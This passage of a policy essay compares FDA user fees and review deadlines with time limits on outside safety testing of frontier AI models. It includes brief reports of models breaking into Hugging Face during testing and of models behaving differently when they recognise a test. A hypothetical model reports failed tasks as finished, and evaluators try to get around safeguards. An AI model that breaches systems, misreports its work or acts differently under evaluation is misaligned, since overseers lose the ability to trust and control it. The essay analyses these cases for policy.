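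The law explains part of this. It protects a minimum level of public spending but sets no minimum number of reviewers, and the administration controls hiring and layoffs. When available reserves exceed 14 weeks of operating costs, the FDA has to lower the next year's fees. The FDA expected its reserves to pass that limit in 2026. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that the programme fee fell by 5.7% for fiscal 2027 even though the base revenue rose by almost 6%. The reserve limit probably helps explain the drop. So if the FDA stays short of staff for long enough, companies eventually pay lower fees.

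The fees may still have partly protected drug review from the cuts. The FDA expected the payroll it covers from fees to fall from $972 million in fiscal 2025 to $910 million in 2026. If the cost of each employee rises by 4%, as it did the year before, that would pay for about 10% less staff time. This drop is smaller than the whole agency's, though the comparison assumes that public money keeps covering a similar share of salaries. The official staffing total for fiscal 2025 rose slightly, to 5,153 staff-years, but it includes the months before the cuts.

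The FDA has kept meeting most of its deadlines. Former FDA commissioner Califf (2026) writes in *Federal Service* that user-fee goals are "mostly being met" and that basic decision-making is intact. Califf strongly opposes the cuts, which makes this favourable judgement more credible. But companies have lost advice from experienced staff, and the parts of the agency that handle inspections and safety after approval are depleted.

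That resembles what GAO found in 2002. When resources are short, managers protect the work that has a fee and a published goal, and other work suffers. Punctual decisions don't show that reviews are as deep as before, because a report on deadlines would look the same whether reviewers were working longer hours, dropping unnecessary tasks or rerunning fewer analyses.

The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 does less to rebuild the workforce than earlier ones. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes it as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than its predecessor and to provide for less hiring. The health secretary has to send it to Congress by 15 January 2027. Asking companies for less makes sense while the FDA can't spend what it already has. But the agreement will last five years, and a future administration that wants to hire more reviewers may have less fee money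 to pay them.

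## User fees as influence over the reviewer

A company gains from a quick and lenient review of its product. If it can reward a lenient inspector or punish a demanding one, the inspector has a reason to look less closely. Critics of user fees argue that paying for the review gives companies this power.

User fees could give companies influence over the reviewer in three ways. If companies choose their own inspector, as device makers in Europe choose a notified body, an inspector who asks too many questions may lose the customer. If companies negotiate the inspector's goals, they can help decide how long a review should take and what counts as good performance, though they can't affect who reads an application. And an inspector who meets the same companies for years, and whose salary they fund, may come to see them as clients even if no one applies pressure.

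### Why a drug company cannot choose its reviewer

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to apply to the FDA and cannot go to another agency instead. The law requires it to pay a fee, and the amount does not depend on whether the FDA approves the drug. The fees go into a common pool, so a company cannot cut the pay of a reviewer whose work it objects to.

Inside the FDA, some applicants may have a little choice over who reviews their drug. Three-quarters of the 72 companies that answered a survey by the HHS Office of Inspector General said reviews were inconsistent across the drug centre's 15 divisions. One company suggested that this might lead some applicants to shop for a division when a drug could fit more than one.

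The industry as a whole has more influence than any single company, but companies that bargain as a group may ask for less leniency than each would ask for alone. This is because each company would like an easy review of its own drug, but all of them benefit if doctors trust FDA approval.

### Who negotiates the goals

The FDA negotiates its commitment letter mainly with drug and biotechnology trade associations. Talks on the agreement for 2028 to 2032 began in late 2025, with a steering committee and smaller groups on subjects such as finance and the review process.

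The February 2026 minutes, summarised by RAPS, show the FDA and industry editing the text together. Industry negotiators proposed changes to a draft passage on patients' experience of their disease, and the FDA agreed to respond with its own revision. The industry negotiators also asked why the FDA had reported higher spending on pay in 2025 despite the layoffs. They used their influence to protect review capacity by seeking confirmation that a proposed reserve for reviewer staffing could pay only for staff.

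Patient and consumer groups have a weaker position than industry. The law requires the FDA to hold a public meeting before its talks with industry, consult these groups at least monthly during the talks, publish minutes, and take comments on the draft agreement. But the groups do not attend the sessions where the FDA and industry negotiate the wording, and they cannot block an agreement. GAO's 2002 statement that the FDA developed its goals with consumer, patient and industry representatives makes the arrangement sound more equal than it is. Some patient groups also press for faster access to drugs rather than slower reviews, and some accept donations from drug companies.

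Congress can change the fee agreement that the FDA negotiates with industry, though it seldom does. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a lapse in the fees after September 2027 would risk longer reviews and delays for patients. The FDA has more to fear from a lapse than companies do, since the fees pay many of its reviewers. But companies would also suffer if those reviewers left, so an industry threat to let the fees lapse is not very believable. Industry's leverage probably matters most on details that the FDA would rather concede than fight over for months.

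Companies do not always get their way in fee negotiations. In February the FDA proposed adjusting fees to favour companies that run their first human trials in the United States. Industry negotiators replied that the fee programme might not be the right tool and that the change could have unintended consequences. FDA officials later said the finished proposal reflected "America First" principles, according to RAPS's *Graham* (2026), so the administration evidently shaped it too.

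### How negotiated goals could affect depth

The FDA's main goals measure how quickly it acts and responds to companies. An FDA manager can meet all of them without knowing how many trials reviewers reanalysed. If companies ask for things that are easy to count, managers will tend to prioritise those, so reviews can become shallower even if no company asks for that.

The proposed agreement could make reviews deeper or shallower. The Chamber supports a commitment to give companies feedback on the label one to two months before the goal date, which could ease the final rush. It also supports new transparency requirements for information requests late in the review. These could discourage trivial questions, but they might also make a reviewer hesitate to raise an important worry that is still vague.

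Sidney Wolfe, who founded Public Citizen's health research group, thought the influence went beyond the money. In *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval*, Wolfe (2014) points to the changes in law and attitude that came with the fees and each renewal. One change gave the FDA power to require studies after approval, which may tempt it to postpone safety questions it should settle before approval. Wolfe co-wrote the 2014 study by Frank and colleagues, and acknowledged that it could not link the rise in safety problems to the funding.

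### What reviewers reported in 1998 and 2003

Surveys of FDA staff are the most direct evidence on whether reviewers feel this influence. For *FDA Medical Officers Report Lower Standards Permit Dangerous Drug Approvals*, Lurie and Wolfe (1998) sent a questionnaire to 172 of the physicians who review new drugs. Only 53 (31%) replied. Nineteen of them named a total of 27 drugs they had reviewed in the past three years that the FDA had approved against their judgement. Five named six drugs that they thought the FDA had wrongly rejected.

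This imbalance may simply reflect the larger number of approvals, rather than a bias toward approval. If the FDA approves four or five drugs for each one it refuses, and reviewers disagree with the same share of approvals and refusals, they will name four or five times as many wrongful approvals as wrongful refusals.

Of the 38 physicians who compared the situation with the years before 1995, 34 said they felt more pressure to approve drugs quickly. Thirteen physicians described 18 occasions when a supervisor had asked them to change their opinion, usually in favour of approval. Eight reported 14 cases in which someone, usually an office director, had told them not to present their own views or data to an advisory committee.

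Lurie and Wolfe also asked where the pressure for speed came from. Twenty-six physicians named the leadership of the drug centre, 19 named Congress and 18 named the drug industry. Some disagreed that faster reviews were a problem, and one called them "long overdue". The questions compared current reviews with those before 1995, when the fees had already begun, so the effect of the fees cannot be separated from other causes. Public Citizen was a known critic of the FDA, which may have made unhappy reviewers more likely to reply.

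The Inspector General ran a larger and more neutral survey a few years later. About 846 drug reviewers were eligible and 401 replied, an estimated 47%. Of those who replied, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend its approval, despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality. That is around 72 people, or 8.5% of those eligible even if none of the non-respondents had felt such pressure. But 78% of respondents were confident in the FDA's decisions about whether drugs worked.

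Some reviewers may have been afraid to reply, since the FDA hosted the questionnaire on its own internal network. An internal survey by the FDA's drug centre in September 2000 had a better sample, with 136 replies from 188 randomly selected reviewers. A third of those who replied did not feel comfortable expressing a differing opinion. When the Inspector General's staff read the files on all 15 new molecular entities approved in fiscal 2001, they found only one documented disagreement.

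### The 2006 survey and its follow-up

The *2006 UCS and PEER Survey of U.S. Food and Drug Administration Scientists* (2006), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and a partner organisation, covered the whole agency. The two groups wrote to 5,918 scientists, and just under 1,000 (about 17%) replied. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how well the FDA served different groups, respondents gave industry the highest average, 3.8, compared with 3.5 for the public and 3.4 for patients.

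They also answered questions about improper interference in FDA decisions. The table adds together those who knew of "many", "some" or "few" cases.

| Source of interference | Scientists who knew of cases |
|---|---|
| Commercial interests | 47% |
| Political appointees at the FDA or its parent department | 43% |
| Members of Congress | 38% |
| Advocacy groups and other non-governmental interests | 38% |
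| Political appointees elsewhere in government | 32% |

The figure for commercial interests includes failed attempts, and many respondents may have had the same few cases in mind. The survey also included scientists who worked on food, where companies paid no comparable fees, and companies had reasons to lobby the FDA long before they funded it. The survey therefore shows that interference was a common concern, but not that fees caused it.

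Results broken down by centre come closer to testing the effect of fees. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Food and Drug Administration Scientists' Survey* (2006), 19% of scientists in the drug centre reported pressure to approve a drug despite reservations, almost the same share as in the Inspector General's survey. In the biologics and device centres combined, 28% did. Device companies started paying fees in fiscal 2003, ten years after drug companies did. If fees were the main source of pressure, the drug centre should have had more of it. But the combined figure doesn't show whether the device and biologics centres differed, and drug user fees also pay for reviews of biologics.

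*Voices of Scientists at the FDA* (2012) describes a survey that the Union of Concerned Scientists sent to 7,043 FDA staff in 2011. Of those who replied, 66% thought the agency was moving in the right direction, compared with about a third in 2006, and 75% thought it was protecting public health effectively (Gaffney (2012), *Study of FDA Staff Scientists Finds Lingering Concerns Amidst Improving Outlook*). Companies were still paying for a large share of drug review, so heavy reliance on fees can coexist with fairly good morale. These are general opinions, though, and a reviewer who thinks well of the agency may still have too little time to rerun an analysis.

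### Advising the companies it reviews

FDA staff advise a company on its trials for years and then judge the results. The Inspector General described the agency as working with companies "as partners" before they apply and reviewing their applications impartially afterwards. Ninety-four percent of FDA respondents said contact during development contributed to an effective review. In one meeting that the Inspector General's staff observed, a company proposed testing only a sample of its trial patients for toxic effects, and the FDA encouraged it to test all of them.

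A reviewer who helped design a trial may be slow to find fault with it. The drug centre refused to file 17% of applications in 1993 but only 4% in 2000, which may be a sign of this. Some reviewers thought the centre was accepting applications it should have turned away, and one called the FDA a "victim of its own kindness". Better advice may also have led to better applications, and the figures can't show which mattered more.

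Career prospects could have a similar effect. About a quarter of the staff who left the drug centre in fiscal 2000 and 2001 went to industry. A reviewer who hopes for such a job may not want to offend a future employer. This incentive would exist even if taxes paid for every review.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment terms change what inspectors find comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported their emissions to the regulator.

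As safeguards, auditors needed scientific qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

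The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
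- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers took repeat measurements in both groups. The figures below combine all the air and water pollutants and are calculated from the published estimates.

| | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
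| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors also tended to invent results just inside the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

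Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new terms, so the change was not simply due to honest auditors moving to the new system. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which risked having their electricity cut off.

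The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee without checks, for example, might have paid auditors more for the same invented numbers.

### How much carries over to the FDA

As in the Gujarat reform, a drug company cannot pick its FDA reviewer and pays a set fee into a common pool. The experiment therefore supports the way Congress designed the drug fees more than it supports the critics. It gives more reason to worry about inspectors whom companies hire directly, including notified bodies and some evaluators of AI models. Duflo and colleagues also cite research on two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings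 differed more when the one paid by rated companies had more business at stake.

The FDA has no equivalent of the random repeat checks. A senior colleague checks each drug review, but usually after reading the first reviewer's conclusions and with the same goal date. The Inspector General recommended that the FDA re-examine recent reviews to find out whether staff had been able to work in depth. The FDA could go further and have a separate team redo one important analysis in a random sample of applications, without seeing the original result. Such checks would measure inspection depth directly, which the FDA's performance goals don't.

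An accuracy bonus would be much harder to copy at the FDA. A second engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney within days, but a drug's true risk may take years to emerge, and competent reviewers can disagree about whether its benefits justify that risk. If the FDA rewarded reviewers for matching a second opinion, they might learn to give conventional answers. FDA reviewers, whom the surveys describe as serious scientists under pressure, also differ greatly from Gujarat's auditors, who made up readings.

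### Refusals, reputation and political pressure

The FDA turned down roughly a third of standard applications from fiscal 2024 in their first review cycle. Defenders of the fees argue that such refusals suggest the agency does not simply serve the companies that pay it. But companies can fix and resubmit many of those applications. A high refusal rate is also weak evidence of thorough review, since a reviewer can refuse a drug for an obvious factory fault without having examined its trials closely.

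Concern for its reputation should also restrain the FDA, because approving a drug that became notorious would damage an agency whose authority depends on trust. This works best for mistakes that people will notice. The kind of error that studies of deadlines found most often, such as a missing warning on a label, may never become a scandal. Concern for reputation can also push the FDA toward approval. A recent review of research, described by RAPS (2026), included studies that linked media attention and wealthy advocacy groups to faster approvals. The review also raised the possibility that the FDA avoids advisory committees to limit independent scrutiny.

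The more serious objection to replacing user fees with public money is that it would bring political pressure. Congress would decide each year how many reviewers the FDA could afford, and its members hear from drug companies too. In the 1998 survey, slightly more physicians named Congress than industry as a source of pressure for speed. In 2006, almost as many scientists knew of interference by political appointees as by companies.

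Recent events support this reply, but they also show that fees don't keep politics out. People familiar with the priority voucher programme said that senior officials voted on approvals while staff reviewers had no vote, according to the Star Tribune's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*. The FDA's own rules gave those officials only an advisory role. Reviewers also described pressure to skip steps. In February 2026, Richard Pazdur and Janet Woodcock, both long-time senior FDA officials, said that the old protection against political interference seemed to have gone (The Cancer Letter's *At Friends meeting, Pazdur, Woodcock lament FDA's failure*). The pressure came from the government, even though drug companies were paying for most of the FDA's drug review throughout this period.

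### Drug regulators in other countries

Several other drug regulators depend on fees even more than the FDA does. Maryanne Demasi compared six regulators in *From FDA to MHRA*, a 2022 investigation for the BMJ.

| Regulator | Share of budget from industry |
|---|---|
| Australia | 96% |
| European Medicines Agency | 89% |
| United Kingdom | 86% |
| Japan | 85% |
| United States, human drugs only | 65% |
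| Canada | about 50% |

The agencies have different duties, so the shares of their budgets that come from industry are only roughly comparable. These shares also don't reliably indicate how strict an agency is. In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, against the advice of its outside experts. That December the European Medicines Agency's drug committee recommended refusing it, even though the agency got a larger share of its budget from industry than the FDA did.

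How companies pay fees probably matters more than how much of the budget those fees cover. In the European Union, companies must apply to the EMA for approval of many of the most novel drugs, and the EMA's committee chooses the national experts who lead the review. For some other drugs, the company can choose which country's agency leads the review, and that agency earns a fee for it. National agencies therefore have a reason to compete for applications, as notified bodies do for devices.

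Sweden reviewed Relenza under this kind of system, but a lack of staff could explain the shallow review just as well. A better test would compare how often national agencies reanalyse raw data when a company picks them and when the European committee assigns them the work.

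## Time limits for testing AI models

If the FDA needs longer than planned to review a drug, the company cannot sell it in the meantime. Third-party evaluators of AI models usually cannot delay a release this way. The developer decides whether to invite them, when to give them the model and when to launch it, so they work in whatever time remains before the launch.

### How long evaluators have had

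Developers publish some testing times in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect figures from system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026, and spot-checked the results.

| Model | Developer | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
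| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
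| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR is a non-profit that measures how much models can do on their own, the AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio works on biological risks. They run different tests, and many developers publish no figure, so the table is poor evidence of a trend.

Testers can also have less time than the period between access and release. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. For GPT-4.5, METR spent its seven days testing an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training finished.

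Apollo Research, another evaluator, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Declining was better than issuing a reassuring report based on weak tests, but unlike a refusal by the FDA, it did not delay the release.

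Some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed the voluntary testing arrangement, saying that evaluators who depend on a company's permission have to "stay on [its] good side".

The US government had more leverage that summer. It used export controls to keep Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market for weeks, and OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough. This is a fair complaint about the standard, which a longer review would not have resolved.

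### What evaluators do with more time

Evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can run existing tests and try simple ways around the safeguards, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or build the software that lets a model use tools on a long task. They may not even have time to rerun a test that failed.

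A model might fail a hacking test because it can't do the task, because it refused, or because the evaluator's software crashed. Someone has to read the records to find out which, fix any fault and run the test again. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, reports that repeating tests often exposes scoring errors and results that change with small differences in wording. With more time, evaluators can also correct false alarms, which helps the developer.

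The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes how long the institute's tests take. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If they show something worrying, staff spend one to two weeks on tests tailored to the model, with some work by human experts. The deepest tests take several weeks and can include studies of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help. Three working days would have covered little more than the automated tests, unless the institute has since become much faster.

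### How a rate limit uses up the days

Evaluators often share one connection to the model, Axios reports, with a cap on how much they can use it. Suppose an evaluator has 150 hacking tasks, and each attempt uses about 2 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The developer allows 300 million tokens a day. The running time in days is

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt ÷ daily limit.

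One attempt at every task takes 150 × 1 × 2 million ÷ 300 million = 1 day, so ten attempts at each take 10 days, or 20 days if another evaluator uses half the limit.

Repeated attempts matter because a model may succeed only occasionally. If it succeeds at a task one time in ten, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. In the table, two days are set aside for connecting the model and two for checking and writing up the results.

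| Time with the model | Attempts per task | Chance of a success | Attempts if the limit is shared | Chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 | 27% | 1 | 10% |
| 15 days | 11 | 69% | 5 | 41% |
| 28 days | 24 | 92% | 12 | 72% |

With a week and a shared connection, the evaluator would probably report that the model can't do the task. If a broken tool also spoils 50 of the tasks, repeating three attempts at each takes a day away from checking.

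Hiring more people would speed up a drug review but not these runs, which would need a higher daily limit to go faster. Quadrupling the limit would allow 12 attempts per task in the seven-day window, as many as a shared connection allows in 28 days. Under a rule that sets only the number of days, a developer could comply while giving evaluators a connection too slow to use the time well.

### Twenty business days and thirty days

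The best-known minimum testing time for AI models is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. As quoted by miclchen, the code calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The word "most" leaves room for shorter tests, although Charnock and colleagues at one point call the 20 days a requirement. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, is even less strict, describing at least 20 business days as often necessary for substantially novel systems.

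None of the testing periods in the first table reached 20 business days. GPT-5's came closest, because METR first had access exactly 20 business days before the release, but miclchen could not establish whether METR kept access until then.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, directed US agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and it states that it creates no power to require a licence.

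Twenty business days is four weeks, or 28 calendar days without holidays, so the European and American periods are almost equal. They work in opposite directions:

| Evaluator's time with the model | European norm, at least 20 business days | US framework, up to 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Usually too short | Allowed |
| 29 days | Long enough | Allowed |
| 45 days | Long enough | Too long |

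A developer could offer the US government five days of access and stay within the framework. It could presumably offer 45 by separate agreement, since everything is voluntary. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no timelines for the government to respond, so a developer could give access for the full period and still be waiting for an answer. Skadden, another law firm, advises developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider allowing for up to 30 days in their release plans.

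### Clocks in the proposals before Congress

Congress has not passed any of the three main bills on the most capable AI models. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, had no review period before release. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would instead have to retain a licensed verifier with access to their records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then restrict the model provisionally for 45 days, or for 90 days after a written finding, and would need a new finding to renew the 90-day order.

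These deadlines put the pressure on the government, because if officials are still investigating when an order expires, the developer can return the model to the market even though nobody has shown it is safe. The short limits make sense as protection against an unjustified ban, but the Secretary would need staff who could investigate within 45 days.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A review deadline would matter most under the MONITOR Act, because the developer could not release the model until it was approved. Evaluators inside a company could start testing during training, so they would depend less on the last few weeks before launch.

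OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Anthropic (2026) suggests a minimum testing time without giving a number. Under one of its options, an agency could act if an independent evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access". It could, for example, fine the developer or ban it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. This standard could suit both easy-to-test and hard-to-test models better than a fixed period, but nobody would know for certain how much time was sufficient until the agency or a court decided a case.

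### Testing with and without a veto

Daniel Carpenter has also examined whether the FDA is a good model for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. By this definition, the MONITOR Act would create approval regulation, but OpenAI's plan and the US voluntary framework would not.

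The veto changes how companies behave long before the decision. A drug company runs the trials the FDA wants, the way the FDA wants them, because it can't sell the drug otherwise. It also expects to return with another drug, so it has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Chan describes the opposite situation in AI, where the evaluator has to worry about whether the company will invite it back.

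Carpenter and Ezell don't recommend an FDA for AI. They argue that approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the company, observe the testing, measure known dangers and stop unapproved sales. They think these conditions may not exist yet for AI but could develop. The FDA's powers grew in stages. The 1906 drug law let the government remove harmful drugs from sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became mandatory in 1962.

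### One model under four rules

Suppose an evaluator receives a model on day 0, and the limit is 28 days. On day 18, the evaluator finds that the model sometimes reports a failed task as finished. On day 20, the developer supplies a new checkpoint that it believes fixes the problem and plans to release. The evaluator needs 15 days to repeat the affected tests. Under every rule except the minimum window, the developer can release the model as soon as the evaluator reports.

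| Rule | Release in this case | Days of testing on the released version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum window from first access | Day 28 | 8 |
| Decision deadline, release by default | Day 28 | 8 |
| Decision deadline with a 15-day extension | Day 35, with a limit of day 43 | 15 |
| Deadline that starts when access is complete | Day 35, with a limit of day 48 | 15 |

**A minimum window** removes the evaluator's reason to settle for less evidence in order to finish on time. The evidence for such a window is indirect because drug law has no close equivalent. The main support is the finding that patent examiners search less when they have fewer hours, along with the safety problems among drugs approved near their deadlines. However, a fixed minimum wastes time on easy cases. The drugs the FDA reviewed fastest had fewer safety problems later, and an evaluator who is satisfied on day 15 gains nothing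 by making the developer wait until day 28.

The rule also has to define when the testing window restarts. If it never restarts, as in the table, a developer can replace the model near the end and leave little time to test the new one. If it restarts with every change, even a small safety fix means waiting another four weeks, so a developer might release the faulty version instead.

A deadline after which developers may release a model even if its review is unfinished would protect them from indefinite delay. Concern about delay is reasonable, given how long drug applicants waited before 1992. The rule would also pressure CAISI's managers to request enough staff.

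Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that OpenAI's version would restrict developers least when the evaluator had the least capacity. If three companies submitted models in the same month, CAISI might finish only one evaluation, and the other two models could go on sale without its testing. Khan estimates that a House discussion draft implies funding of about $100 million a year, and expects the scarcest resource to be experts, whom AI companies can pay more. Khan suggests either matching the budget to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

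The case for release by default is weaker for AI models than for drugs, because CAISI could not refuse a model and the developer would lose only some time by waiting for the findings. OpenAI's list of acceptable reasons for missing the deadline ends with "other constraints", which might include a developer's own slow answers. At the very least, the evaluator should publish what it tested and what it had to leave out.

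**An extension** works better for the new checkpoint, which resembles a major amendment to a drug application. The 15 days in the example follow the FDA's draft device rules, under which a late amendment adds three-quarters of the days already elapsed. A change on day 8 would therefore add only six days.

The drug rules offer little guidance on the problem the evaluator found on day 18, since the FDA generally can't extend a review just because a statistician doubts data already in the file. An AI evaluator should be able to extend testing, perhaps once, to investigate an unexplained result, if it names the result and the test that would explain it. Someone other than the officials who promised a fast review should decide whether to extend, to avoid the voucher programme's problem.

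**Starting the testing period only when the evaluator has complete access** gives the developer a reason to settle on a final version early. The FDA's filing check works similarly for drug applications. For an AI model, complete access could mean the release version, a connection fast enough for the planned tests, and the documents the evaluator needs. The evaluator may also need a version without the usual refusals, to see what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

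Because someone has to judge whether a submission is complete, an evaluator that had fallen behind could gain time by complaining about a missing document, much as a device reviewer can stop the clock by sending a long letter. Publishing a checklist and giving the evaluator only a few days to object would limit this. The FDA's 15-day check of device submissions is a workable model.

Starting the review period once testers have complete access seems the best of the four options for handling a late change to the model, since the developer controls when the final version is ready. It wouldn't help if a problem appeared on the last day, so it would work better with a single extension for unexplained results. Both rules need a threshold for how large a change must be to count. OpenAI asks for such a threshold so that minor updates don't each need a new evaluation.

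### The developers' case on cost and delay

Outside testing takes time from the developer's staff as well as the evaluators. The staff have to set up secure access, answer questions and watch for leaks, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests need more of this oversight. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a developer's full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. It suggests focusing on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. That is sensible when time is short, but an evaluator who only checks the developer's results is less likely to find a danger the developer never tested for.

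Delay probably matters more to developers than these costs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 just 73 days after Opus 4.5. A 28-day delay would take up 38% of that gap, a far larger share than it would of a drug's development time. But much of the testing can happen while the developer finishes its own checks and prepares the launch, so METR's three weeks with GPT-5 may not have delayed the model's release.

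Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day window could also hurt customers by delaying new capabilities for companies that rely on these models. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that delaying a powerful model could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. It also argues that large companies can survive a delay more easily than start-ups.

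These are good reasons to avoid an open-ended review, but weaker reasons to object to a four-week one. During those four weeks customers still have the previous model, while a patient waiting for a first treatment may have nothing. The rule would affect small companies only if it covered their models, and most of the proposals apply to a handful of very large developers. The possible harm is also different because it could include a catastrophe, which Khan points out is not undone by liability afterward.

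OpenAI argues more convincingly that developers can learn from each of many small releases, but might save up improvements for one large, less predictable change if every release meant a month's wait. A possible solution is to vary the length of testing, as the FDA does when it reviews medical devices. It spends about 20 times as many hours on an application for a higher-risk device as on a typical application for a device that resembles an older product. An AI rule could likewise set a few days of testing after a minor update and several weeks after a large jump in ability.

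### Where AI differs from drugs

Drug reviewers work from a more or less fixed file, while AI evaluators produce much of their evidence themselves, so another week can bring new results as well as more analysis. Cutting evaluators' time is therefore likely to do more damage than cutting drug reviewers' time. But evaluators can always try another prompt, so some limit is necessary to get a decision.

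A drug is also the same chemical for every patient, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of people. Developers and customers can change an AI model's abilities after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to decide what counts as a new product. Even 28 days of testing the right checkpoint would reveal little about a version with new tools six months later. Testing after release could fill the gap, but by 2013 drug companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do later studies of drugs approved in 2008, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

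AI models may differ most from drugs in that they can cause harm before release. An unapproved drug can be stored safely, but thieves can copy a model, and its developer may use it internally for months. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that external release is "no longer the important barrier for harm" and that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests.

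If Hobbhahn is right, a testing window just before launch starts too late under any of the four rules. Evaluators could instead test at set points during training, or before the developer gives its own staff wide access. Anthropic's proposal partly does this by requiring an independently reviewed risk report at least every six months, which must also cover substantially riskier internal models. But six months is a long time when a company can release two models within 73 days, and Anthropic accepts that reports may need to be more frequent.

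AI tests are also much less mature than drug trials. Doctors know how to look for liver damage and have decades of figures on how often it occurs. AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes, and they mostly test for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to how bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

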